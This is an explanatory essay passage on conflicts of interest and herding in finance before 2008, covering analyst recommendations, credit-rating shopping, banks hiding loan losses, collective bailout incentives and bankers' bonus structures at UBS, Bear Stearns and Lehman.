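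Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters' analysts, who may also know more than their rivals because they helped to examine the company before the sale, make better recommendations. They studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after analysts were first allowed to comment, those at the lead underwriter issued 50% more buy recommendations than those at other firms. They tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while analysts elsewhere recommended shares that had been rising. Over the two years from the first sale, the companies that underwriters recommended did worse than those recommended by other firms by more than 50 percentage points.

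At 12 of the 14 main brokers, the firm's recommendations of its own clients did worse than its recommendations of other companies. The client relationship therefore explains the underwriters' weaker recommendations better than a difference in the quality of their analysts does.

Investors partly discounted recommendations from underwriters' analysts. Prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended a share and 4.4% when any other analyst did. Michaely and Womack thought this discount was too small. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, also found that conflicts made analysts more optimistic, especially in the late 1990s, but in their data the market discounted the conflicted opinions properly, even during the bubble. A share's performance in the year after a changed recommendation was unrelated to how conflicted the analyst was. Both studies may be right,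 because the companies in the first had only just begun trading and investors had little other information about them.

### What the 2003 settlement changed

After the dot-com crash, regulators accused ten large firms of letting their bankers influence research. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), the firms agreed in April 2003 to pay $487.5 million in penalties, give up another $387.5 million, and provide $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. A federal court approved the settlement that October, and two more firms joined in 2004.

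The settlement and the rules that accompanied it separated research from investment banking. Bankers could no longer help decide what analysts earned, and analysts could no longer receive a share of banking revenue or solicit banking business. At the firms that settled, a chaperone had to be present when analysts and bankers talked.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic recommendations soon became less common and more informative. Madureira had reported in 2004 that analysts were no longer more optimistic about companies their own firms had underwritten. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, twenty years after the settlement, in which analysts' best ideas had improved for institutions but not for small investors.

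Analysts' pay fell too. The median bonus at the bank Groysberg and colleagues studied dropped from $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. They attribute at least part of the drop to the slump in trading and share issues, which began before the settlement. Some of the best-known analysts left for better-paid work. Research published by the Cato Institute found that 31% of the star analysts who left investment banks after the reforms went to hedge funds and other investors, compared with 24% before.

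In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining restrictions because newer industry rules covered the same conflicts, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). In *Time to Move On*, Cook, the head of FINRA, which wrote those rules, defends the decision against criticism from the former SEC chairman Arthur Levitt.

The settlement removed a reason for analysts to flatter banking clients, but it did not require banks to pay analysts for being right over several years. The votes of institutional clients still mattered, and many of those clients owned bank shares. The settlement dealt with research on shares, whereas the securities that failed in 2007 and 2008 were debt.

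### Dissent about the banks

The pay records cover every industry and stop in 2005, so applying them to the analysts who followed banks takes some inference. Those analysts risked predicting losses too early. Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, earned more than $21 billion in 2006, and its huge mortgage losses only appeared in the last quarter of 2007. An analyst who had forecast those losses for 2005 or 2006 would have been in Laura's position, wrong for two years and less accurate than colleagues who had noticed nothing.

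Meredith Whitney, who covered banks at CIBC World Markets, had better timing. On October 31, 2007, she downgraded Citigroup and argued that it needed to raise more than $30 billion in capital, probably by selling assets and cutting its dividend. The shares fell about 7% the next day, when the whole market fell more than 2%. Citigroup's chief executive resigned within a week, and the bank cut its dividend in January. Whitney became one of the most famous analysts on Wall Street and opened her own research firm in 2009.

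Her case shows that dissent could be very well rewarded. Much of her reward came through public recognition, which Groysberg and colleagues found to be worth more than good stock-picking. But she published after subprime lenders had begun to fail and two weeks after Citigroup had reported a steep fall in profits. Events proved her right within weeks, so she didn't have to survive years of looking wrong.

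Whitney is also famous because she was right, and analysts who gave similar warnings in 2005 and lost their standing would be much harder to find. In December 2010 Whitney herself predicted a wave of 50 to 100 large defaults by American local governments. It did not come, and her reputation suffered.

### Who paid the credit raters

An analyst's conflict of interest was indirect, since the companies she covered paid her employer for other services. Issuers paid the credit raters directly to rate their securities. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, describe the process for mortgage securities. The issuer approached one or more agencies, which studied the deal and gave a provisional rating. The issuer could then change the deal to get a better rating, accept the rating and pay for it, or pay a smaller fee to decline it and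 try another agency.

Letting issuers choose their rater could inflate ratings even if every rater was honest. Suppose three agencies sincerely estimate that the AAA tranche can safely make up 78%, 80% and 82% of a pool of mortgages. An issuer who wants to sell as much AAA debt as possible will hire the third, so investors see only the most generous opinion. The first agency keeps losing business, which gives it a reason to raise its estimate to 82%.

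Issuers seem to have used this freedom more as the boom went on. In Lugo and colleagues' sample of securities that agencies later downgraded or put on watch, all three main agencies had rated 75% of those issued in 2003, but only 22% of those issued in early 2007. The share with a single rating rose from 1% to 12%. Fitch, the smallest of the three, lost the most coverage, from 79% of the 2003 securities to 25% of those from early 2007.

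The FCIC reported that Moody's earned $887 million from rating mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products in 2006, or 44% of its revenue, up from $199 million in 2000. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager there, told the commission that managers knew they could lose their jobs if they lost market share. Moody's executives denied putting market share ahead of sound ratings. In its 2011 report, a US Senate subcommittee, which published many of the agencies' internal emails, blamed inaccurate ratings on competition for business and on statistical models built with too little data on risky loans and falling house prices.

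If Kolchinsky was right, a rating manager's incentives resembled those of the bankers she dealt with. Her superiors could see her market share immediately, but nobody would know for years whether the ratings were sound.

### How the agencies responded to one another

Rating agencies had to protect their reputations as well as please their clients. Lugo and colleagues cite a model by Stolper in which agencies gain by giving the same ratings. If every agency gave high ratings to securities that later fail, investors can't tell whether the agencies were careless or the shock was unforeseeable. If one agency had given a warning, the others would look bad. Other theorists predict that an agency with a weaker reputation will follow its rivals more and influence them less.

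Fitch was the natural candidate for that role. It had about 15% of all outstanding ratings, against about 40% each for Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), and markets reacted less to its downgrades than to theirs. Lugo and colleagues studied 9,242 tranches backed by home loans, all issued before June 2007, that at least one of the three agencies downgraded or put on watch over the next four years. For each agency, they estimated the chance on any day that it would downgrade a tranche for the first time, and how much that chance rose once a rival had done so. They controlled for the tranche's remaining cushion against losses, its original grade, the borrowers' credit scores and the identity of the issuer.

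| Agency deciding | After a downgrade by Moody's | After a downgrade by S&P | After a downgrade by Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | – | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +64% | – |

Suppose Moody's has a 0.2% chance of downgrading a tranche on any day, or about 6% over a month. The monthly chance rises to about 13% if S&P has already downgraded the tranche, and to 7% if only Fitch has.

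The original grades also affected how quickly agencies downgraded. Moody's was about 60% quicker to downgrade when it had started with a higher grade than S&P. Fitch was 32% quicker when Moody's had started lower, but a lower original grade from Fitch had no clear effect on either Moody's or S&P.

By July 2011, Fitch and Moody's agreed on 33% of the tranches that Fitch had originally graded higher, but on only 20% of those that Moody's had graded higher. For Fitch and S&P, the figures were 37% and 14%. Fitch was apparently more willing to lower its grades to match its rivals' than they were to lower theirs to match Fitch's.

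If two agencies both learn that borrowers have stopped paying, they will downgrade at about the same time without either copying the other. Lugo and colleagues accept this, but argue that common news can't explain why some rivals had more influence than others. Fitch usually acted first, moving before S&P on 64% of the tranches they both rated and before Moody's on 55%. This is evidence against the idea that Moody's and S&P had more influence because they got the news earlier.

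That reply leaves open the possibility that part of what looks like mutual influence was a shared method. Moody's and S&P had given exactly the same grade to 75% of the tranches they both rated, while each agreed with Fitch on only about 20%. If the two large agencies used similar models, the same bad news would have pushed both toward a downgrade at about the same time, and Fitch at a different time. Fitch also went first so often that it seems odd to call it the timid follower.

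The agencies' ratings also did not converge overall. By July 2011, Moody's and S&P agreed on fewer than a quarter of the tranches they had both rated, compared with three-quarters before the crisis. After the losses, ratings were spread across many more grades, which left more room for disagreement.

### Copying, shared error and pressure from issuers

All of this concerns how quickly the agencies admitted a mistake, but the mistake was in the original ratings. In June 2007, about 97% of the tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated were still investment grade (BBB or better). There had been few downgrades to serve as a warning. Lugo and colleagues counted only 570 downgraded tranches of this kind between January 2000 and June 2007, about half of them in the last five months.

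Agencies probably didn't simply copy each other's original grades, because in principle an agency didn't learn its rivals' grades until the security was on sale. But it could still guess them. Lugo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, who compared CDO ratings with the results of the agencies' own models. Moody's and S&P raised their grades further above those results when they expected the other's model to be more lenient. This is intentional herding by the counterfactual test, since each agency changed its grade because of what it expected its rival to do. But the likely motive was to keep a client who could go elsewhere, rather than to learn from the rival or avoid being wrong alone.

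Moody's and S&P could also have given the same wrong grade in good faith, without pressure from issuers or attention to a rival, if both had assumed in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country. Their high rate of exact agreement would be consistent with both this explanation and mutual adjustment to win business.

Comparing securities that had one rating with similar securities that had three could help show whether issuers shopped for generous grades or all three agencies just shared a bad assumption. If the shared assumption was the only problem, the securities with one rating should have done no worse. If issuers had shopped, those securities should have done worse, because issuers would have turned away the stricter agencies. Lugo and colleagues found that S&P's daily chance of downgrading was about 56% lower for tranches with three ratings than for those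 with one, and Moody's was about 35% lower. They read this as a sign of shopping. However, these estimates apply to tranches that neither rival had yet downgraded, which is a good sign for a tranche with three ratings but uninformative for a tranche with one, since it had no rival ratings to downgrade. Some of the gap would therefore have appeared even without shopping.

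## Why banks take the same risks at the same time

A bank may copy its competitors because its managers think those competitors know something they don't. Economists also have explanations that apply particularly to banks. Managers can hide bad loans until other banks admit to theirs, governments are more likely to rescue many failing banks than one, and a bank that stays out of a boom falls behind its competitors.

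### Hiding bad loans

A bank that wanted only to maximize its profits would never knowingly lend to a project worth less than it cost. In *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, Rajan (1994) tried to explain why bank managers with short horizons might make such loans. According to *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* (2017), his theory must assume that banks can briefly make their profits look better than they are, and that investors care less about a manager's ability in a recession, when they expect every manager to do badly.

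The first assumption is realistic. A manager who expects to lose money on loans should add to the bank's loan-loss reserve and count the addition as an expense, which lowers profits. But the value of a loan is partly a matter of judgment. Dahl, O'Keefe and Hanweck describe in *The Influence of Examiners and Auditors on Loan-Loss Recognition* how a manager can conceal a bad loan. She can give the borrower longer to repay, lend him new money to keep up his payments, or relax the loan's conditions so that he isn't in default.

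Suppose Maria runs a bank and learns that a property developer won't repay $10 million. She can admit the loss now, or lend him another $5 million to keep up his payments and eventually lose that too. Suppose also that half of all managers are able. As in the version of Rajan's model in *Curbing the Credit Cycle* (Aikman, Haldane and Nelson, 2010), able managers' loans always do well in normal times, but everyone's loans fail in a downturn. In normal times, less able managers' loans do well half the time. Investors believe Maria's accounts, but they aren't sure whether there is a downturn.

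| Investors' estimate of the chance of a downturn | Chance that Maria is able, if she admits the loss | Chance that she is able, if she hides it | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 67% | 58 points |
| 50% | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| 90% | 49% | 67% | 18 points |

If Maria would sacrifice $5 million of the bank's money to gain 30 points but not to gain 27, she hides the loss in good times and admits it once investors think a downturn is as likely as not. Investors judge the chance of a downturn partly by what other banks report. Each bank that admits losses therefore makes it easier for the next to do the same, and losses hidden for years can become public within a few months.

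Maria follows her competitors because she can excuse her losses by pointing to theirs. She learns nothing from them about the developer, since she already knows that he won't repay. Aikman and colleagues quote Keynes's 1931 remark that a "sound" banker is one who, when ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way with his fellows".

In Rajan's model, when the economy is neither very strong nor very weak, managers may all hide their losses or all admit them, depending on what they expect the others to do. Aikman and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that each banker observes the state of the economy with a small error. Bankers then hide their losses whenever the economy seems stronger than a certain threshold. The threshold is lower if they care more about reputation, and higher if hiding a loss costs more in the long run.

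If Rajan is right, a bank's loan-loss reserves should depend on what other banks report as well as on its own loans. He considered the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s consistent with his theory. Banks there had expanded their property lending at twice the national rate in the 1980s, and 46 of them failed in 1991. But when property prices fall across a region, many banks' loans go bad at the same time, so their reserves would rise together even if no bank had hidden anything.

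*Problem loans at New England banks, 1989 to 1992* traces the large differences in performance among these banks to managers' deliberate choices about risk rather than to a lack of skill. If so, investors who took a loss as a sign of incompetence were partly mistaken. The finding also shows that some managers had declined risks that neighboring banks took.

Evidence from larger banks is harder to reconcile with Rajan's theory. Stever and Wilcox (2007), in *Regulatory discretion and banks' pursuit of "safety in similarity"*, studied the 30 largest American banks in each year from 1976 to 2005. After allowing for each bank's own condition, they found that banks reported smaller losses and set aside less for future ones when the rest of the industry was weak. Under Rajan's theory, managers should do the opposite, because a weak industry gives them an excuse for losses.

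Stever and Wilcox think that regulators give banks more latitude when many are in trouble. After Mexico defaulted in 1982, American regulators did not make banks set aside large reserves against their loans to developing countries. The largest banks began to admit massive losses only in 1987, when they had more capital to absorb them. But Stever and Wilcox also cite a study of more than 6,000 banks in which examiners were slightly stricter during the credit crunch of 1989 to 1992. Regulators may have protected the largest banks but not the small ones, in which case Rajan's account could still explain what happened in New England.

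Banks were also slow to admit losses in the 2008 crisis. Leuz (2020) and his co-authors found that banks recognized loan losses later than markets expected them to, and concluded that managers' reporting incentives played a key role. *Banking with overreaction*, a study of listed American banks from 1988 to 2019, suggests instead that managers become too optimistic when recent losses have been low and sincerely underestimate future ones.

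A manager can't hide a loss until a loan has gone bad. Rajan's theory may therefore explain why banks kept lending to struggling borrowers and were slow to admit losses on them, but it is less useful in explaining why they bought mortgage securities that still seemed sound.

### Being rescued together

If one bank fails, a healthy competitor can buy it. If many fail at once, there may be no healthy buyers left, and the government may find a rescue cheaper than the damage to the economy. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in *Too many to fail*, show that banks therefore have an incentive to take risks that will go wrong at the same time.

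Suppose Eastbank and Westbank each choose between lending to property developers and lending to oil companies. Both kinds of lending earn the same profit. Each has a 10% chance of ruining the bank, and the two risks are independent. If one bank fails alone, its owners lose everything and the survivor buys it at a bargain price, gaining $20 million. If both fail, the government rescues them, and each bank's owners keep $30 million that they would otherwise have lost.

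| | Same risk | Separate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both fail | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that only Westbank fails | 0% | 9% |
| Eastbank's average gain from rescue | $3.0 million | $0.3 million |
| Eastbank's average gain from buying Westbank | $0 | $1.8 million |
| **Total** | **$3.0 million** | **$2.1 million** |

The banks do better by taking the same risk, although it makes a double failure ten times as likely. If buying a failed competitor were worth $40 million instead of $20 million, separate risks would bring in $3.9 million and the banks would prefer them. In general, banks prefer the same risk if a rescue is worth more to their owners than buying a failed competitor.

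The government would like to promise never to rescue anyone, but the banks won't believe the promise because the government will want to break it once both banks have failed. In a 2008 paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggested subsidizing healthy banks to take over failed ones. This does about as much good in a crisis as a rescue, but it rewards the bank that survives, so banks have a reason to take different risks.

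Acharya and Yorulmazer expect small banks to have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. A large bank can hope for a rescue even if it fails alone, while a small bank can hope for one only if other banks fail at the same time.

American regulators have at times behaved as the model assumes. Sharma and Banerjee (2022), in *Do financial regulators act in the public's interest?*, studied 1,385 failures handled between 1984 and 1992 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. They estimated that a failing bank had a 27% chance of receiving financial assistance when the economy and the industry were in distress, and a 4% chance otherwise. The separate insurer for savings and loan associations, which mainly financed home mortgages, assisted about 70% or more of failures in both good and bad conditions. Its insolvency in 1989 cost taxpayers $132 billion.

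Sharma and Banerjee consider the FDIC's pattern sounder, because banks that fail in a general slump are less likely to have caused their own problems. But it also rewards banks for failing together. A savings and loan manager who could count on help in any conditions had good reason to be reckless, but no special reason to take the same risks as everyone else.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show that banks can herd even if the central bank helps them only by cutting interest rates. A cut helps every bank that has to renew its borrowing in a crisis, but it also takes income from savers, finances poor projects and encourages banks to gamble again. Some of these costs are about the same whether one bank is in trouble or twenty, so the central bank will accept them only if many banks need help.

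Suppose a bank can earn an extra $20 million in a normal year by borrowing for a month at a time instead of for several years. One year in ten, lenders panic and refuse to renew the loans, which costs the bank $300 million unless the central bank cuts rates. On average, borrowing short loses the bank $12 million a year without a rate cut and earns it $18 million with one. If the central bank will cut rates once six banks are in trouble, a manager should borrow short if he expects at least five other banks to do so, and otherwise should not.

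Mistakes can also start this kind of herding. If five banks take on short-term debt because they underestimate the danger, a sixth that understands it then has good reason to do the same. Breaking large banks into smaller ones wouldn't help, because the central bank responds to the total amount of short-term borrowing. Farhi and Tirole favor limiting that borrowing instead.

Besley and Hennessy's letter to the Queen offers some evidence that people expected to be able to clean up after a crisis. It describes a broad consensus before 2008 that it was better to deal with the aftermath of a bubble than to try to prevent it. The mild American recession after the dot-com crash had encouraged this view. But the letter describes opinion about economic policy, and a banker who shared that opinion might have thought a crisis too unlikely to plan for. The theory also requires that a rescue leave something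 for the people who chose the risk. If a rescue saves only a bank's creditors, the bank's managers and shareholders have less reason to take the same risks as other banks.

### Keeping up with competitors

Shareholders often compare banks by return on equity, which is profit divided by the money shareholders have in the bank. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets and earn $1 billion a year. One has $10 billion of shareholders' money and returns 10%. The other has $5 billion, borrows more, and returns 20%. A 5% fall in the value of their assets would wipe out all the shareholders' money in the second bank and half of it in the first. Until that happens, the cautious bank's managers have to explain why their return is half their competitor's.

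Aikman and colleagues call this pressure "keeping up with the Goldmans", after the investment bank Goldman Sachs. On its own, it explains why banks take more risk but not why they take the same risks. They are more likely to take the same risks if they are competing for the same deals.

The best-known evidence is a remark that Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, made to the *Financial Times* in July 2007 about lending to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. In the passage that *Time* reproduced, Prince denied that Citigroup was pulling back from this lending. He said things would get "complicated" when the music stopped, but while it was playing, "you've got to get up and dance".

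Two weeks later, lending for buyouts was already faltering. Breakingviews (2007) reported that Citigroup was stalling over a £2.4 billion loan for the purchase of the record company EMI. According to Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on the State of LBO Finance* (2007), banks gave up trying to sell about $20 billion of debt from the buyouts of Chrysler and Alliance Boots and had to keep it.

A columnist in The Independent later picked out "got to" as the instructive part of Prince's remark. The phrase suggests that he felt he had little choice, and he clearly expected the boom to end at some point. But he also said in the same interview that so much money was available that the trouble in subprime mortgages wouldn't end the boom. If he believed that, he may have kept lending because he expected it to stay profitable for a while longer. He didn't express private doubts about mortgage securities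 or say whether he feared losing clients, shareholders or his job.

Economists have used Prince's remark to support theories about reputation and about collective rescues, though he mentioned neither. Aikman and colleagues cite it for their model of reputation, and misdate it to 2006, before the mortgage boom collapsed. Farhi and Tirole cite it to illustrate why a bank that expects a collective rescue should not play safe.

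Bankers may also follow fashion. In a 1996 book quoted in *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013), Jepma and co-authors wrote that "fashion and sense of honour" influenced banks' decisions to join syndicated loans, which several banks share, and that people sometimes agreed too readily.

Besley and Hennessy's letter is much more about misplaced confidence than competition. They wrote that many people, including the Bank of England, had warned of the dangers, but most people were convinced that banks knew what they were doing. One major British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. They mostly studied particular products or loans and often lost sight of the danger to the whole system. Besley and Hennessy called the result "a failure of the collective imagination".

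This counts against the idea that bankers saw the danger and kept quiet, but it is weak evidence. The letter summarizes one forum, and the participants included officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator, who might well have preferred to blame a shared failure of imagination rather than poor supervision. Not all the participants agreed with the letter, either. Brittan (2009), in *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs*, wrote that although the Academy had listed him as a participant, he had to dissociate himself from its views.

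### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation gives a bank a different reason to care what its competitors do, so researchers could look for different evidence of each.

| Explanation | What competitors' choices change | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying for information | The manager's opinion of the investment | Banks follow the best-informed lenders, and stop when they can see the evidence for themselves |
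| Hiding bad loans | How investors judge a loss | Banks lend new money to borrowers who can't pay, and raise reserves soon after competitors do |
| Being rescued together | The chance of government help | Banks become more alike when a collective rescue becomes more likely, and firms with no hope of rescue don't |
| Keeping up | The cost of staying out | Banks that have fallen behind competitors relax their standards the most |

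Minutes and memos would be even more useful, because they might show whether managers still had doubts when they approved a deal, but most researchers have had only balance sheets.

Uchida and Nakagawa (2007), in *Herd Behavior in the Japanese Loan Market*, applied the LSV measure to lending by about 140 Japanese banks to 11 industries from 1975 to 2002. Regional banks scored about 10 throughout, several times the figure for American mutual funds. The large city banks herded only in some periods, but more than the regional banks during the property and stock market bubble of the late 1980s.

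Uchida and Nakagawa tested how much of this herding was spurious by removing the part explained by each industry's growth and by companies' easier access to the bond market. Most of the city banks' herding disappeared, except in the late 1980s. They call the remainder irrational, but it is only what those two factors don't explain, and managers who followed better-informed banks could have produced the same figures. They also rule out concern for reputation because, they argue, nobody could judge a manager by his lending to a single industry. That seems hasty, since some banks' fortunes depended on property.

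The measure can also understate how similarly banks behave during a boom. In 1990 almost every city bank increased its lending to every industry. No industry stood out from the average, so the measure fell sharply even though the banks were behaving almost identically.

A study also titled *Herd Behavior in the Japanese Loan Market* examined which banks moved first, using lending by region from 1980 to 1999. In big cities, local banks followed the major banks, and in regional cities they followed one another. This order suggests imitation, but as with the fund managers, some banks may have reacted more slowly to the same conditions.

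The Japanese results give mixed support to the idea that competition causes herding. Regional banks faced less competition than city banks but herded more steadily, and city banks stopped herding after 1997, when competition was fiercer. Uchida and Nakagawa concluded that strong competitive pressure keeps banks from herding. But during the bubble, when keeping up with rivals would have mattered most, city banks herded the most.

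Stever and Wilcox provide the most direct evidence on whether American banks grew more alike. They found that when the industry was weak, the largest banks took more similar risks and moved toward the industry average faster. Nonbank financial companies showed almost no such tendency. If a shared shock were the whole explanation, those companies should have grown more alike too, so the difference suggests that banks were responding to lenient regulators.

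But this pattern does not explain the mortgage boom. Acharya and Yorulmazer had expected banks to herd more when the industry was strong, as it was before 2007. Stever and Wilcox's results imply that the boom should have made banks less alike, although their data end in 2005. Evidence from Europe is also unfavorable to the rescue theory. Molyneux and co-authors studied bank mergers in nine EU countries from 1997 to 2007. They found that mergers that brought a bank more government protection were associated with a higher chance of rescue, but they found no sign that these banks became more dependent on their peers.

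Before the crisis, banks came to share an important weakness, their reliance on lenders who could leave quickly. Farhi and Tirole report that ordinary customers' deposits fell from 58% of American commercial banks' liabilities in 2002 to 52% in 2007. Many large banks had also promised emergency funding to conduits, off-balance-sheet companies that had almost no capital and borrowed for less than a month on average. In January 2007, the borrowing of Citibank's conduits equalled 77% of the bank's own capital. The figure for the Dutch bank ABN Amro was 201%. Managers may have accepted this danger because they expected help if every bank ran short of cash at once. But conduits also let banks get around capital requirements, so each bank had reason to set one up whatever its competitors did.

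## How bankers were paid before 2008, and whether pay explains the losses

Traders, desk heads and executives each decided what to buy, and each had their own pay arrangement, although the theories about rescues and competition treat a bank as a single decision-maker. Before 2008 their pay depended much more on the current year's profit than on how the investments later performed. These arrangements are fairly well documented, but it is harder to show that they caused the losses, because anyone who expected house prices to keep rising might have bought the same securities under almost any contract.

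### A typical bonus

A trader at a large firm earned a salary and an annual share of a bonus pool. In *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Forum, a body of regulators, central banks and finance ministries, describes how firms set these bonuses. Directors usually looked only at the pay of the most senior executives. For everyone else, senior managers bargained with the heads of business units and watched what competitors were offering. Risk was seldom a main consideration.

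Most directors thought of pay and risk as separate subjects. Pay was meant to attract able people and make them work hard, and risk managers were meant to keep them within limits. The Forum accepted that bonus incentives would have done no harm if those limits had worked perfectly. But the risk managers were paid much less and had much less standing than the people they supervised. Adair Turner, then head of the British financial regulator, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that "the poachers are better paid than the game-keepers". In 2006 Bear Stearns paid its chief executive and two co-presidents more than ten times what it paid its chief risk officer, according to InvestmentNews' *Crisis panel verdict*.

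Many firms also measured performance with a separate set of internal accounts, in which they could count income expected in future years as current profit, even though they might never receive it. For complicated securities with no market price, firms calculated the profit with a model, which traders could sometimes influence.

Firms paid part of the bonus in shares, which employees usually had to hold for some years. The shares gave senior people a reason to care about the firm's future, but a weaker one than partners had in the old Wall Street partnerships, where they had to put their own money into the firm. William Cohan, a former banker who writes about Wall Street, blamed the end of the partnerships when he spoke to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). "Human beings do what they get rewarded to do," he said. Prager (2012), in *The Financial Crisis of 2007/8*, opens with the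 Wall Street abbreviation IBGYBG ("I'll be gone, you'll be gone"), taken from the commission's report.

Banks rarely clawed back bonuses, and bonuses did not fall nearly as fast as profits. In July 2009 Andrew Cuomo, the attorney general of New York, published a study of nine banks that had taken government money. The table uses his figures for five of them, taken from CNNMoney's *No profits?* (2009) and the extracts reprinted in Biloxi's *NY AG's bank bonus report* (2009). The last column adds the bonuses back to the profit, ignoring tax.

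| Bank | Profit in 2008 | Bonuses for 2008 | Bonuses as a share of profit before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Loss of over $27 billion | $5.3 billion | – |
| Morgan Stanley | $1.7 billion | $4.5 billion | 72% |
| Goldman Sachs | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | 68% |
| JPMorgan Chase | $5.6 billion | $8.7 billion | 61% |
| State Street | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 21% |

Cuomo emphasized that three of the banks paid more in bonuses than they made in profit. That comparison sounds worse than it is, because banks calculate profit after paying their staff. Citigroup is more striking, because it would have lost about $22 billion even without paying bonuses. CorpWatch's *Big Banks Paid Billions in Bonuses Amid Wall St. Crisis* reports that about 5,000 people across the nine banks received more than $1 million each.

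Bonuses for 2008 can't have caused losses on securities that banks bought in 2006. They matter only if people in 2006 expected bonuses to be protected from losses. Merrill Lynch's behavior in 2007 suggests that the expectation would have been reasonable. Merrill normally based bonuses on the whole firm's revenue, but it dropped the practice that year after one division suffered large losses. John Finnegan, who had headed its compensation committee, indicated in testimony that keeping the practice would have damaged morale. Cuomo also found that banks felt obliged to pay bonuses because competitors would otherwise poach their staff, which made it hard for any bank to cut bonuses alone.

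### Full pay for a position that failed

The Swiss bank UBS is the best-documented case of a trading desk with these incentives. It wrote down about $42.8 billion between 2007 and the middle of 2008, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation. About half of this came from super senior CDOs, the tranches that ranked above the ordinary AAA tranches. UBS held $50 billion of them. It had created many of them and kept them because outside investors didn't want their low return. But Salmon points out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* that it had also bought $20.8 billion from other parties.

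A super senior tranche paid only slightly more than UBS's cost of borrowing. But the bank had an excellent credit rating and lent to all its desks on the same favorable terms, so a desk could borrow from the bank, buy the tranche and keep the difference, which is called a carry trade. On many of the tranches, the desk bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses, which looked sufficient based on past price movements. It then treated the position as fully hedged, and the position no longer appeared in the risk reports that senior managers saw.

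Suppose Omar, a trader at a similar bank, buys $1 billion of super senior CDOs. After paying for funding and protection, he expects the CDOs to earn the bank 0.1% a year, or $1 million, for seven years. The bank counts the whole $7 million as profit on the day of the trade and gives him 10% of it, $500,000 in cash and $200,000 in shares that he must hold for three years.

The next year the securities lose 30% of their value. The protection covers the first 3%, so the bank loses $270 million. If its share price falls by 80%, Omar's shares are worth $40,000, and he has made $540,000 from the trade. If the bank had paid him only as the income arrived, he would have received $100,000 for the first year and nothing afterward.

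Omar also has a reason to make the position as large as he can. The margin is so thin that he needs $10 billion of securities to earn a $7 million bonus. The Swiss regulator similarly observed that at UBS, a carry trade in super senior CDOs was attractive only in very large amounts.

*UBS and the pay problem* (Labour and Capital, 2008) reprinted the findings on pay from UBS's April 2008 report to its shareholders. UBS admitted that it booked the profit on many trades on the first day, so their later performance did not directly affect bonuses. It based bonuses on revenue after staff costs, with no formal allowance for whether the revenue would last. It also gave traders the same credit for using the bank's cheap funding as for skill, which made fake alpha very easy to produce. Fees also pushed the CDO desk toward riskier deals. A $1 billion CDO made from lower-rated tranches earned $12.5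 million to $15 million in fees, compared with $3 million to $5 million for one made from high-grade securities.

UBS itself thought its pay system had contributed to the losses, but its regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to get a higher bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions seem to have believed in them. Their reports to senior management stayed optimistic until mid-2007, and in spring 2007 they added more super senior CDOs and considered asking for permission to hold still more. The bank's own research analysts had been publishing gloomy material about subprime loans, including a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

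This is weaker evidence of a sincere mistake than it first appears. The regulator relied largely on UBS's own inquiry and on conversations with people at the bank, who were unlikely to admit that they had gambled for a bonus. The word "solely" also sets a high bar, because a bonus could have been one motive among several. And a trader who wants a first-day profit will write optimistic reports and ask for higher limits whether or not he believes in the trade. The research analysts provide better evidence, because they were willing to publish bad news and still missed this danger.

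The UBS case is only partly consistent with herding. The bank wanted to overtake its direct competitors, and its managers felt under pressure because its bond business had fallen behind theirs. Charles Prince described the same pressure to keep up at Citigroup. But some of UBS's direct competitors started to cut back their mortgage business in the third quarter of 2006, and UBS kept expanding for another nine months. If UBS had been copying its competitors' current decisions, it would have slowed down too.

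### Whether executives kept their gains

Many commentators thought the collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers showed that pay did not explain the losses. Top executives at both firms had very large shareholdings in their own companies and lost most of that wealth in 2008. The commentators argued that if incentives had driven these executives, they would have been more careful with their own money, so they must have misjudged the risk.

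In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) checked the assumption behind this argument by adding up what the top five executives at each firm took out between 2000 and 2008. All figures are in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
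| Net cash from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Chief executive's paper loss from the 2007 peak | Over $900 million | $931 million |

The two teams therefore took out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion, well above what their holdings had been worth at the start, while shareholders who held on from 2000 lost most of their money. Neither firm took back any of the bonuses, even though the profits they were based on had largely disappeared. Both teams had sold more shares by the end of 2007 than they held in 2008, though James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, had kept about twice as many as he sold.

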